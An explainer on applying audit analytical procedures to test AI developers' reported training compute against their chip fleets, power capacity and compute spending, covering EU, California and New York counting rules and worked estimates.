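# Checking reported AI training compute against a developer's total chips and spending

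## What is an analytical review, and what would it compare at an AI developer?

An analytical review is an audit test that compares a reported figure with an independent expectation built from related data. (Auditing standards use the term "analytical procedures".) Suppose a chain of shops reports sales of $700 million for the year. Its auditor knows that the chain has 100,000 square metres of selling space and that shops of this kind usually take about $5,000 a year per square metre, so the auditor expects sales of about $500 million. The $200 million gap is too large to leave unexplained, so the auditor investigates the sales figure. The gap does not prove that the accounts are wrong, because the chain may have built up a large online business, which needs no shop floor.

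The same reasoning could apply to a company that develops large AI models. The company may state how much computation it used to train a model. It also owns or rents a limited number of chips, pays bills for them, and uses them for plenty of other work. A reviewer who knows enough about the chips, the bills and the other work can check whether the stated figure is consistent with them.

### The four steps

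Most of the world's auditors follow ISA 520, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Australia's conforming version is the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 520 Analytical Procedures* (2021). For public companies in the United States, the equivalent is the PCAOB's *AS 2305*; the PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is the US audit regulator. The accountancy body ACCA breaks the procedure into four steps:

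1. Build an independent expectation of the figure from reliable data.
2. Fix the investigation threshold, which is the largest difference the auditor will accept without asking further.
3. Compute the difference between the expectation and the reported figure.
4. Investigate any difference above the threshold, with evidence that goes beyond management's word.

The first step matters most. Under AS 2305, the auditor considers whether each input came from outside the company or inside it and, if inside, whether it came from people independent of those responsible for the figure under test. It also matters how precisely the inputs predict that figure. ASA 520 gives the example of a block of flats, where the number of flats, the rents and the vacancy rate predict rental income so well that the auditor may need no further check, provided the inputs are sound. A comparison of profit margins is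 weaker evidence for a revenue figure and works best alongside other tests.

The auditor sets the threshold before calculating the difference because an auditor who has already seen a gap of 8% will find it easy to believe that 10% is acceptable. In the fourth step, the auditor asks management to explain the difference and then looks for other evidence that supports the explanation. According to ACCA, the explanation has to cover the whole difference, not just the part that exceeds the threshold.

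Managers who can override a company's controls can also adjust the accounts so that a false figure still looks plausible next to the others. For that reason, the PCAOB considers analytical review, on its own, poorly suited to detecting fraud.

Both standards were still in force in early December 2026, although the IAASB has started to replace its own. The IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 520 on 5 August and is taking comments until 15 December. The draft keeps the four steps but makes them stricter. According to the AUASB's consultation paper *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the expectation would have to be precise enough to detect a misstatement. The threshold could not exceed "performance materiality", a working limit that auditors set below the amount that would matter to a reader of the accounts. The IAASB's *Summary Work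 Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027. The board wants to allow at least 18 months between approval and the date the revision takes effect, so the present version should last until about 2029.

The American revision has stalled. In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed a new AS 2305, outlined in its *Substantive Analytical Procedures*. The proposal included a ban on "circular auditing", in which the auditor builds the expectation from the company's own figure or from information derived from it. In May 2026 the board's new leaders dropped nearly all pending rule-writing projects, as Bloomberg Law reported in *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The November 2026 agenda, in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, has no project on AS 2305, so the text that the board took over from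 the accounting profession in 2003 still applies. The point about circularity still matters because it is an easy mistake to make with AI developers. If an analyst estimates the size of a company's fleet from its reported training compute, the two will match even if the reported figure is wrong.

### The quantities at an AI developer

The review tests a developer's *reported training compute*, which is the number of FLOP the developer states it used to train a given model. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Some laws place duties on developers that train a model with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^25 FLOP. This amount is the *reporting threshold*, which is separate from the investigation threshold in the audit steps.

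Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips that carry out very many such operations in parallel. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google makes its own accelerators, called TPUs. An *accelerator-hour* is one accelerator available or rented for one hour. Accelerator-hours, or chip-hours, are the industry's standard billing unit, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), so a reviewer can convert both a cloud invoice and a list of hardware into the same unit.

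A large developer usually runs several generations of chip, and newer chips do more computation per hour. Analysts therefore convert a mixed fleet into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

No accelerator keeps up its peak speed in real work. It stands idle for moments while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and in training it often recomputes intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. *Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model needs, with the repeated ones left out. (A related measure, hardware FLOP utilisation, includes them.) Baker and colleagues describe an MFU of around 50% as common in training, but they also put the range of chip utilisation across all kinds of work at below 1% to around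 90%. A reviewer needs a value for MFU because it links the reported FLOP to the hours on the bill:

accelerator-hours used = reported FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × MFU)

An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format commonly used for training. At a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 40%, it delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per hour. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million H100-hours, or about a month on 10,000 chips.

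The reported figure normally covers the *final training run*, which produced the released model. This may be several runs if the developer first trained the model on a large body of data (pre-training) and then refined its behaviour (post-training). *Inference* means running a trained model, for customers or the company's own staff. A good deal of a developer's computing is neither final training nor inference. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data, abandon runs that go wrong and train models that the company never releases.

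### Remainder and residual

If a reviewer puts all of these in the same unit, over the same period, they have to add up:

**capacity = reported training + other research + inference + idle time + residual**

Capacity is the amount of computing the developer's whole fleet of chips could deliver in the period. The reviewer takes the training figure from the developer, estimates capacity, research, inference and idle time from other evidence, and calls whatever is left over the *residual*. The equation therefore always balances, so the balance is not evidence that the reported figure is correct. The usefulness of the check depends on how well the reviewer can estimate the terms.

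The identity is another form of the audit test. The reviewer subtracts expected research, inference and idle time from capacity to get the expected training compute. The residual is this expected figure minus the reported one, which is the difference in the third audit step. A positive residual means the developer reported less training compute than expected, and a negative one means it reported more.

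The residual differs from the *remainder*, which is capacity minus only reported training compute. The two can be far apart, as they are for a hypothetical developer that runs 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year and reports one model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, trained at an MFU of 40%.

| | Million accelerator-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 876 | 100% |
| Reported training compute | 35 | 4.0% |
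| Remainder | 841 | 96.0% |
| Expected other research | 350 | 40.0% |
| Expected inference | 330 | 37.7% |
| Expected idle time | 130 | 14.8% |
| Residual | 31 | 3.5% |

Any developer with customers and a research staff will have a large remainder, so a remainder of 96% is not a sign of misreporting. The residual, which is only 3.5% of capacity here, is the part worth questioning.

The 3.5% residual is 31 million accelerator-hours, which at the same MFU would supply about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly enough to train a second model the size of the reported one. But if the reviewer's estimate of research use is a tenth too low, the true figure is 385 million hours and there is no residual. A residual large enough to hide a frontier model can therefore be smaller than an ordinary estimating error.

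AUASB guidance for financial auditors contrasts profit margins, which tend to be consistent from one period to the next, with discretionary expenses "such as research or advertising", which are less consistent. At an AI developer, research may be one of the largest items in the total, and management can move chips between research and inference as it likes. The test there seems closer to the comparison of profit margins than to the block of flats example, so it provides useful corroboration but is seldom enough by itself.

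According to the PCAOB's standard, monthly figures are generally more effective than annual ones, and comparisons by location are usually more effective than those for a whole company. The same should be true for training runs. A run that fills one data centre for two months would account for most of that site's chip-hours in those months, but could easily go unnoticed in the company's total for the year.

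### Why understatement is harder to catch

A reviewer can sometimes tell that a developer has overstated its training compute because the reported figure exceeds what its chips could deliver. For example, a developer with 10,000 H100s might report that it trained a 10^27 FLOP model within a year. Running at full peak speed day and night, those chips could deliver only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The claim is false unless the developer used chips that the reviewer does not know about. The reviewer can reach this conclusion without estimating how much compute went to research or inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation, applies the same logic to cloud customers, whose total compute use is an upper bound on the compute used by any single workload, even when nobody knows what the workload was.

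The limit only catches gross exaggeration, though. The developer in the table could double its reported figure and still be far below its capacity.

Understatement has no such limit. Suppose that developer used 70 million accelerator-hours on the final run and reported 35 million. It could attribute the other 35 million to experiments, inference or idle chips. A landlord who hides rent can similarly claim that flats were vacant, but an auditor can visit a flat and see whether anyone lives there. An invoice for accelerator-hours looks the same whether the chips ran a final training run or a thousand small experiments. Where legal duties begin above a certain amount of compute, a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to report too little. A regulator would therefore worry most about understatement, which this test is least able to detect.

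Baker and colleagues borrow the International Atomic Energy Agency's distinction between "correct" and "complete" declarations. A developer could give a correct figure for every model it declares and still leave one out. Completeness is hard to check in ordinary accounts too, because an omitted item leaves no entry for the auditor to inspect, and this is one of the situations for which AS 2305 recommends analytical procedures. But accelerators have many uses, whereas a shop's selling space has essentially one, so the reviewer of an AI developer has to account for all the other uses before a missing training run would show.

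### How far the idea has got

ISA 520 and AS 2305 govern audits of financial statements, which do not normally include a FLOP count, so neither standard requires anyone to check one in this way. Research on AI governance uses the term *compute accounting* for stricter checks. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, the term means estimating how much compute a customer has used on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues use it for comparing the sources of compute with its uses, with an outside party verifying the declared uses and adding them up, ideally to 100% of the total. Their method would use verified amounts for research and inference, whereas an analytical review uses expected amounts.

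That would leave less room for a hidden training run, but it would require far more access. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that a data centre operator would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They judged that the vast majority of the verification approaches they reviewed still needed years of research and development.

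Some of that work is now under way in laboratories. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used 23.4 hours of recordings of the electric current that a GPU drew while idle, training and running inference. A detector that had learned only from the idle and inference recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator trains a model while the inspectors make their reference recording, the detector can later miss hidden training.

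The simpler test, comparing reported training compute with total capacity, needs no such equipment. But the research on verification consists of proposals and experiments like these, and describes no regulator or audit firm that makes this comparison as a standard procedure.

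## What do developers report as training compute, and what does the figure leave out?

The check starts with the developer's own figure for training compute, which few laws require it to report. As of December 2026, the European Union requires developers of the largest models to give regulators a FLOP count. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but do not require them to report the figure. A US federal order called for reports on large training runs and large clusters of chips, both of which this check needs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The rules also differ on what training compute includes, so a developer can truthfully give two figures for the same model.

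### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, shows that the amendments of that month did not change this threshold. The Commission can still change it through secondary legislation.

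A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve their chips long before a large run, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they notify the Commission at that point; otherwise they keep monitoring compute for the rest of the model's life. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it. A figure filed before training is a forecast, so if the developer later extends the run or cuts it short, its bills will not match the notification, even though nobody has misreported anything.

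The technical documentation is a better source for a reviewer because the provider has to keep it up to date. *Annex XI* of the Act requires it to include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. This duty also applies to general-purpose models well below the systemic-risk threshold (the Commission's rough cutoff for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP), although many open-source models are exempt. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the documentation only on request.

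The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a documentation template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Developers use it to report the FLOP count, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the energy used. They also report training time in "hardware days", broken down by type of chip. The AI Office could therefore compare the FLOP count with the reported chip time.

The form's sample entries, which are not meant to describe one real model, illustrate such a comparison. They list 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips, 200,000 days on H100s and a training compute of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At their peak speeds for 16-bit numbers, those chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the developer would have needed an MFU of 86%, far above the usual 50% or so. But an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the implied MFU would fall to about 53% if the H100s had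 used those throughout. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the reviewer has to find out which number format the developer used. The form also lets providers round hardware days to one significant figure, so "200,000 H100 days" could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000.

All of this information is about the chips used for one model. The form has no field for the total number of chips the provider runs, so it does not show the provider's total capacity.

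Some training falls outside these duties because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trains a large model and never releases it may therefore have nothing to declare. However, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service it sells.

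The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

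### Accepted methods and tolerated error

Providers may use any estimation method, and the Commission describes two. The hardware-based method rearranges the earlier formula for accelerator-hours, multiplying chip time by peak speed and average utilisation to estimate compute. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

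The architecture-based method works from the model and its data. For many large language models the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

If a developer calculated its FLOP count from chip-hours, checking the count against those chip-hours is circular. An architecture-based count does not depend on chip-hours, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence. In a study for the Commission's research centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list agreement between measurement methods as one possible way to verify training compute, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring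 of large clusters.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A notification of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore acceptable if the true amount lies between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25. Within the same tolerance, a provider could estimate in good faith that a model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the notification threshold, and so not notify, when it really took 1.2 × 10^25. A reviewer who investigates a discrepancy of less than 30% for a single model would be asking for more accuracy than the Commission does.

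### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law does not require any of these documents to state how much compute the developer used. If a developer acknowledges that the law covers one of its models, outsiders learn only that the model took more than 10^26 operations.

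New York's RAISE Act also uses compute to define its scope. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws give developers training models with close to 10^26 operations a reason to care how they count compute, but neither provides a figure for a reviewer to test.

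### The revoked federal order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, went further than either state. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This requirement initially applied to clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second.

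That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speeds. Such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at an MFU of 40%. Its theoretical maximum is about 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. With both reports, an official could have compared the declared training runs with what the declared clusters could deliver at each site. The check needs both, because the training report contains the developer's claim and the cluster report provides an independent figure for what the developer could have trained.

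Even these two reports would have been hard to match. If a developer rented its chips, a cloud company might have filed the report on the cluster, and the official would still have needed to know who rented which part and when. Clusters below the reporting threshold would have been missing. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

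### What the figure includes

The EU has the most detailed counting rules. For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs to that class, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. SB 53's rule is much shorter and says the total has to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

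Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data if the data is private, including the compute for samples the developer discards. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer does not need to count that compute, because people may be unable to tell the data from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its reported figure by publishing its synthetic data, without using less compute. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

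In the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. California names reinforcement learning explicitly. In the EU, the compute used for the adjustments clearly counts. The compute used for the attempts should also count under the broad definition, since the model's new abilities come from them, but a provider could argue that it doesn't count under the narrower one. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a separate reward model, which some developers use as the grader.

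Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model and get much of the teacher's ability at a lower cost. The Commission counts the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data, but does not require the provider to count the teacher's own training. SB 53 has no rule on teachers. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendments, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations that took.

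When a developer fine-tunes its own model, both the EU and California add the original model's compute to the new model's total. If the developer builds two models on one base and reports the full total for each, adding those totals counts the base run twice, although the chips performed it only once.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company cannot know or estimate the original amount, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that becomes a provider documents only its own changes. A reviewer checking the modifier's compute against its chips should likewise exclude the base model's training, which ran on another company's chips.

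*Discarded runs and experiments.* The Commission excludes compute that helped the model only through lessons people learnt. Its examples are failed experiments in synthetic data generation and exploratory research that leads to better training techniques. It does not mention abandoned training runs, but the exclusion seems to cover a run from which the developer kept only lessons. If the developer reused the run's weights, the compute used to produce them would count. SB 53 mentions neither experiments nor abandoned runs.

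The Commission also leaves out model evaluations, safety testing and operations that developers repeat to save memory. A reviewer has to account for all of this excluded work separately when comparing the reported figure with the developer's total chips and spending.

### Counting the whole project

Narrow definitions reward developers for moving work out of the category that counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed seven principles intended to make that harder:

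1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out what other people spent on existing, openly available resources.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
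6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that either one can trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the standards regularly.

The first principle mainly addresses distillation. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training budget of $6 million. DeepSeek made it partly by distilling its own stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but the $6 million excludes the compute used to train R1. Casper and colleagues also want developers to count discarded branches of training and repeated operations. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the final version, published in July 2025, excludes it.

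Casper and colleagues acknowledge that counting all compute is difficult because research rarely belongs to one model. If an experiment improves five later models, a developer could count its full compute toward each of them, split it between them or treat it as general research. That choice can determine whether a model meets a legal threshold. It matters less when checking the company's total compute, as long as the experiment is counted exactly once.

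The fifth principle is therefore the most useful one here. The itemised report would list each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, with its purpose, the calculation, the evidence for any estimate or exemption, and the resulting cost and compute. A reviewer could match each line with invoices and cluster records instead of guessing a single large figure for "other research". For this purpose, the report would also need to include the chip hours used for safety work that is exempt under the third principle, because that work uses chips even if it does not count towards the threshold.

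The sixth principle is also relevant to the check. If a developer pays another company to run a model for it, the developer may not know how many operations that took, but it knows what it paid. Casper and colleagues see operation counts and spending as safeguards for each other in cases of error or fraud. They concede that detailed reports would burden developers and could expose sensitive information, and they take no position on how high the thresholds should be.

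### One project, two lawful figures

Suppose a developer trains a large teacher model that it never releases, uses it to write private training data, and then trains a smaller model for release. The amounts below are invented, in units of 10^25 FLOP. The Californian column follows a literal reading of SB 53, under which a developer counts only the kinds of work the law names.

| Activity | Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53, read literally | Casper and colleagues |
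|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 9 | – | – | 9 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Pre-training the released model | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| Safety testing | 1 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **34** | **12** | **9** | **33** |

The developer would report 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to the EU, but in California it could report 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, just under the 10^26 threshold, and conclude that SB 53 does not apply. A California court might disagree, because the law specifies what the total must include but does not exclude everything else. Both figures are defensible until a court or the legislature settles the point. The chips performed 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly four times the lower figure.

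The difference between the two lawful figures is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 21 million H100-hours at an MFU of 40%. If a reviewer assumed that the Californian figure already covered synthetic data, those hours would be left in the residual, and the developer would wrongly appear to be hiding a training run.

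## How can a developer's total capacity and spending be established?

A reviewer compares the reported FLOP count with the developer's total computing capacity, which developers rarely publish. The reviewer can estimate capacity from the number of chips, the electrical power of the data centres that house them, or the developer's spending on computing. Different organisations hold these records, which seldom cover exactly the same chips or months.

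### Chips

The best record of the chips a developer uses is their owner's inventory, but the owner is often another company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that belong to their parent companies, which need many of them for other purposes. Outsiders can't see these inventories, so they have to rely on chip makers' sales, company announcements, financial filings and studies of individual data centres.

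Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, combines such evidence in its AI Chip Users explorer, a public dataset launched in September 2026. Its earlier datasets cover how many AI chips the makers have sold and who owns them, whereas the new one estimates who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the estimates include all the compute each developer uses for research, training and inference. Epoch starts from a developer's own disclosures of power capacity where there are any, and fills the gaps with filings, analysts' estimates and its own work on large data centres. These are its figures for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

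| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies inside the interval. The interval is narrowest for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

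The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are the widest, even though their parent companies' chip totals are fairly well known. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were running. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half serves outside customers, and some runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses that buy them through the cloud. DeepMind shares the other half with older internal uses, such as recommender systems. DeepMind therefore uses more than half of Google's total only if Gemini uses more compute in the cloud half than those older uses take from the internal half. Epoch doesn't know either amount, and guesses that DeepMind's share is slightly under half.

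Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, including chips it had not yet installed. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought recommender systems and frontier AI each used about half of its compute. Later that year Meta shifted its priorities sharply towards frontier AI and began renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Both changes gave Meta Superintelligence Labs more compute, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

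Testing Google or Meta as a whole would not remove this allocation uncertainty, because the reviewer would then have to estimate how much compute went to recommender systems and cloud customers.

Sales figures also exceed working capacity, because chips take time to install. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running by then, and if it takes six months, only about 12 million were. CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. A delay of a few months affects a large part of a fast-growing developer's fleet.

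A reviewer also has to decide which chips to count. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and the chips that serve those customers probably do not appear in OpenAI's figures. Epoch estimates that including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. A reviewer can leave these chips out if the estimate of OpenAI's inference also leaves out the customers they serve. Otherwise the reviewer would subtract inference that ran on chips outside the total, and the residual would be too small.

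### Electrical power

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. Its year-end figures were about 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025, though OpenAI labels the last one an estimate. Epoch converted these figures to numbers of chips using the specifications of Nvidia's processors and servers, and assumptions about which chip generations OpenAI had at each date.

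| End of year | Power capacity | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, falls because newer chips do more computing per watt. By the end of 2025, most of OpenAI's computing power came from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. A reviewer who applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power figure would get about 980,000 H100-equivalents, 44% below Epoch's estimate. An estimate based on power therefore depends heavily on the mix of chips, which a reviewer cannot tell from OpenAI's power figures. Rounding adds uncertainty for the earliest year, since "0.2 GW" could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

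Power capacity also sets only an upper limit on the electricity the chips can draw. The data centre's operator and its electricity supplier have meter readings of actual consumption, but a meter for the whole site also counts cooling and any other tenants. Even a perfect reading of the energy used by one developer's chips would show only how busy they were. Determining whether they were training a model or running one would require further analysis.

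The evidence on Anthropic's power capacity comes from an internal OpenAI memo, which put it at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch considers this figure together with what it knows about one Amazon campus in Indiana, where Anthropic used about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips, and about the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere. OpenAI is not a neutral source on a rival, though it may know the market well.

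Because Epoch derived its estimate of OpenAI's chips from OpenAI's power figure, comparing the two would be circular. Spending provides a separate check.

### Spending

The developer and its suppliers have the invoices, and the developer's auditor can inspect them. Outsiders usually depend on leaks until a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing, gave outsiders much better figures.

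Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment of 2 November added the third quarter. The expense for that quarter was $9.863 billion, more than in the previous six months, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. The interim figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A reviewer should also note which version of the filing a figure comes from, because Anthropic has kept amending it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November.

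This expense line combines training with inference. Sacra warns that it also includes other spending beyond serving customers, so comparing it with revenue doesn't give a gross margin. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* discusses an 85% margin in connection with the filing, which may help in estimating the cost of inference, but a reviewer would have to know which costs and which period the margin covers before converting it into compute. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, did give separate figures for research and inference compute in their documents.

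The filing also allows a test of an earlier outside estimate. Epoch had estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute costs from reports in The Information, a technology news site. The site reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch took to mean all research and development compute. It also reported a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. Epoch treated all of that as inference. The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion.

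*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters' account of the draft filing, gives the actual figure as $7.33 billion, so the outside estimate was about 7% too low. The error was larger for Anthropic's total costs, which were $12.65 billion against Epoch's estimate of $9.7 billion. Part of that larger gap may arise because the losses given in press reports exclude depreciation.

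An error of 7% is small for an estimate of this kind. But Epoch started from figures leaked from Anthropic, so the result shows that the leaks were fairly accurate, and it is weak evidence of how well an outsider could do without them. It also tests only the total, so errors in the training and inference estimates could have offset each other. And 7% of a large bill still pays for a lot of computing. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the missing $0.53 billion would pay for 265 million hours, or about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP at an MFU of 40%, which is more than three times the threshold in California's law.

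OpenAI has published no such filing, but the technology writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Just under $17 billion, close to half of the costs, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

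That sum is near the $16 billion that the press had reported as OpenAI's spending on cloud compute in 2025. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. Some of the $17 billion bought no computing, because it was a share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft. The Microsoft figure also excludes what OpenAI paid to rent chips from other companies.

### From dollars to accelerator-hours

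To compare spending with a FLOP count, a reviewer first divides the compute bill by the hourly price of a chip. Epoch used this method to check its power-based estimate of OpenAI's chip fleet. It applied a range of plausible hourly prices to the reported $16 billion and got a fleet of broadly similar size.

The result depends on how OpenAI's fleet grew during the year. Epoch's estimates are for the end of each year, but a bill covers all twelve months, and OpenAI ended 2025 with about four and a half times the computing power it had at the start. If the fleet grew by a constant percentage each month, its average size was

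average = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For OpenAI in 2025, that gives about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

| Assumption about 2025 | Average fleet | H100-hours in the year | Price implied by $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end fleet ran all year | 1,743,000 | 15.3 billion | $1.05 |
| Fleet grew by the same number of chips each month | 1,065,000 | 9.3 billion | $1.72 |
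| Fleet grew by the same percentage each month | 900,000 | 7.9 billion | $2.03 |

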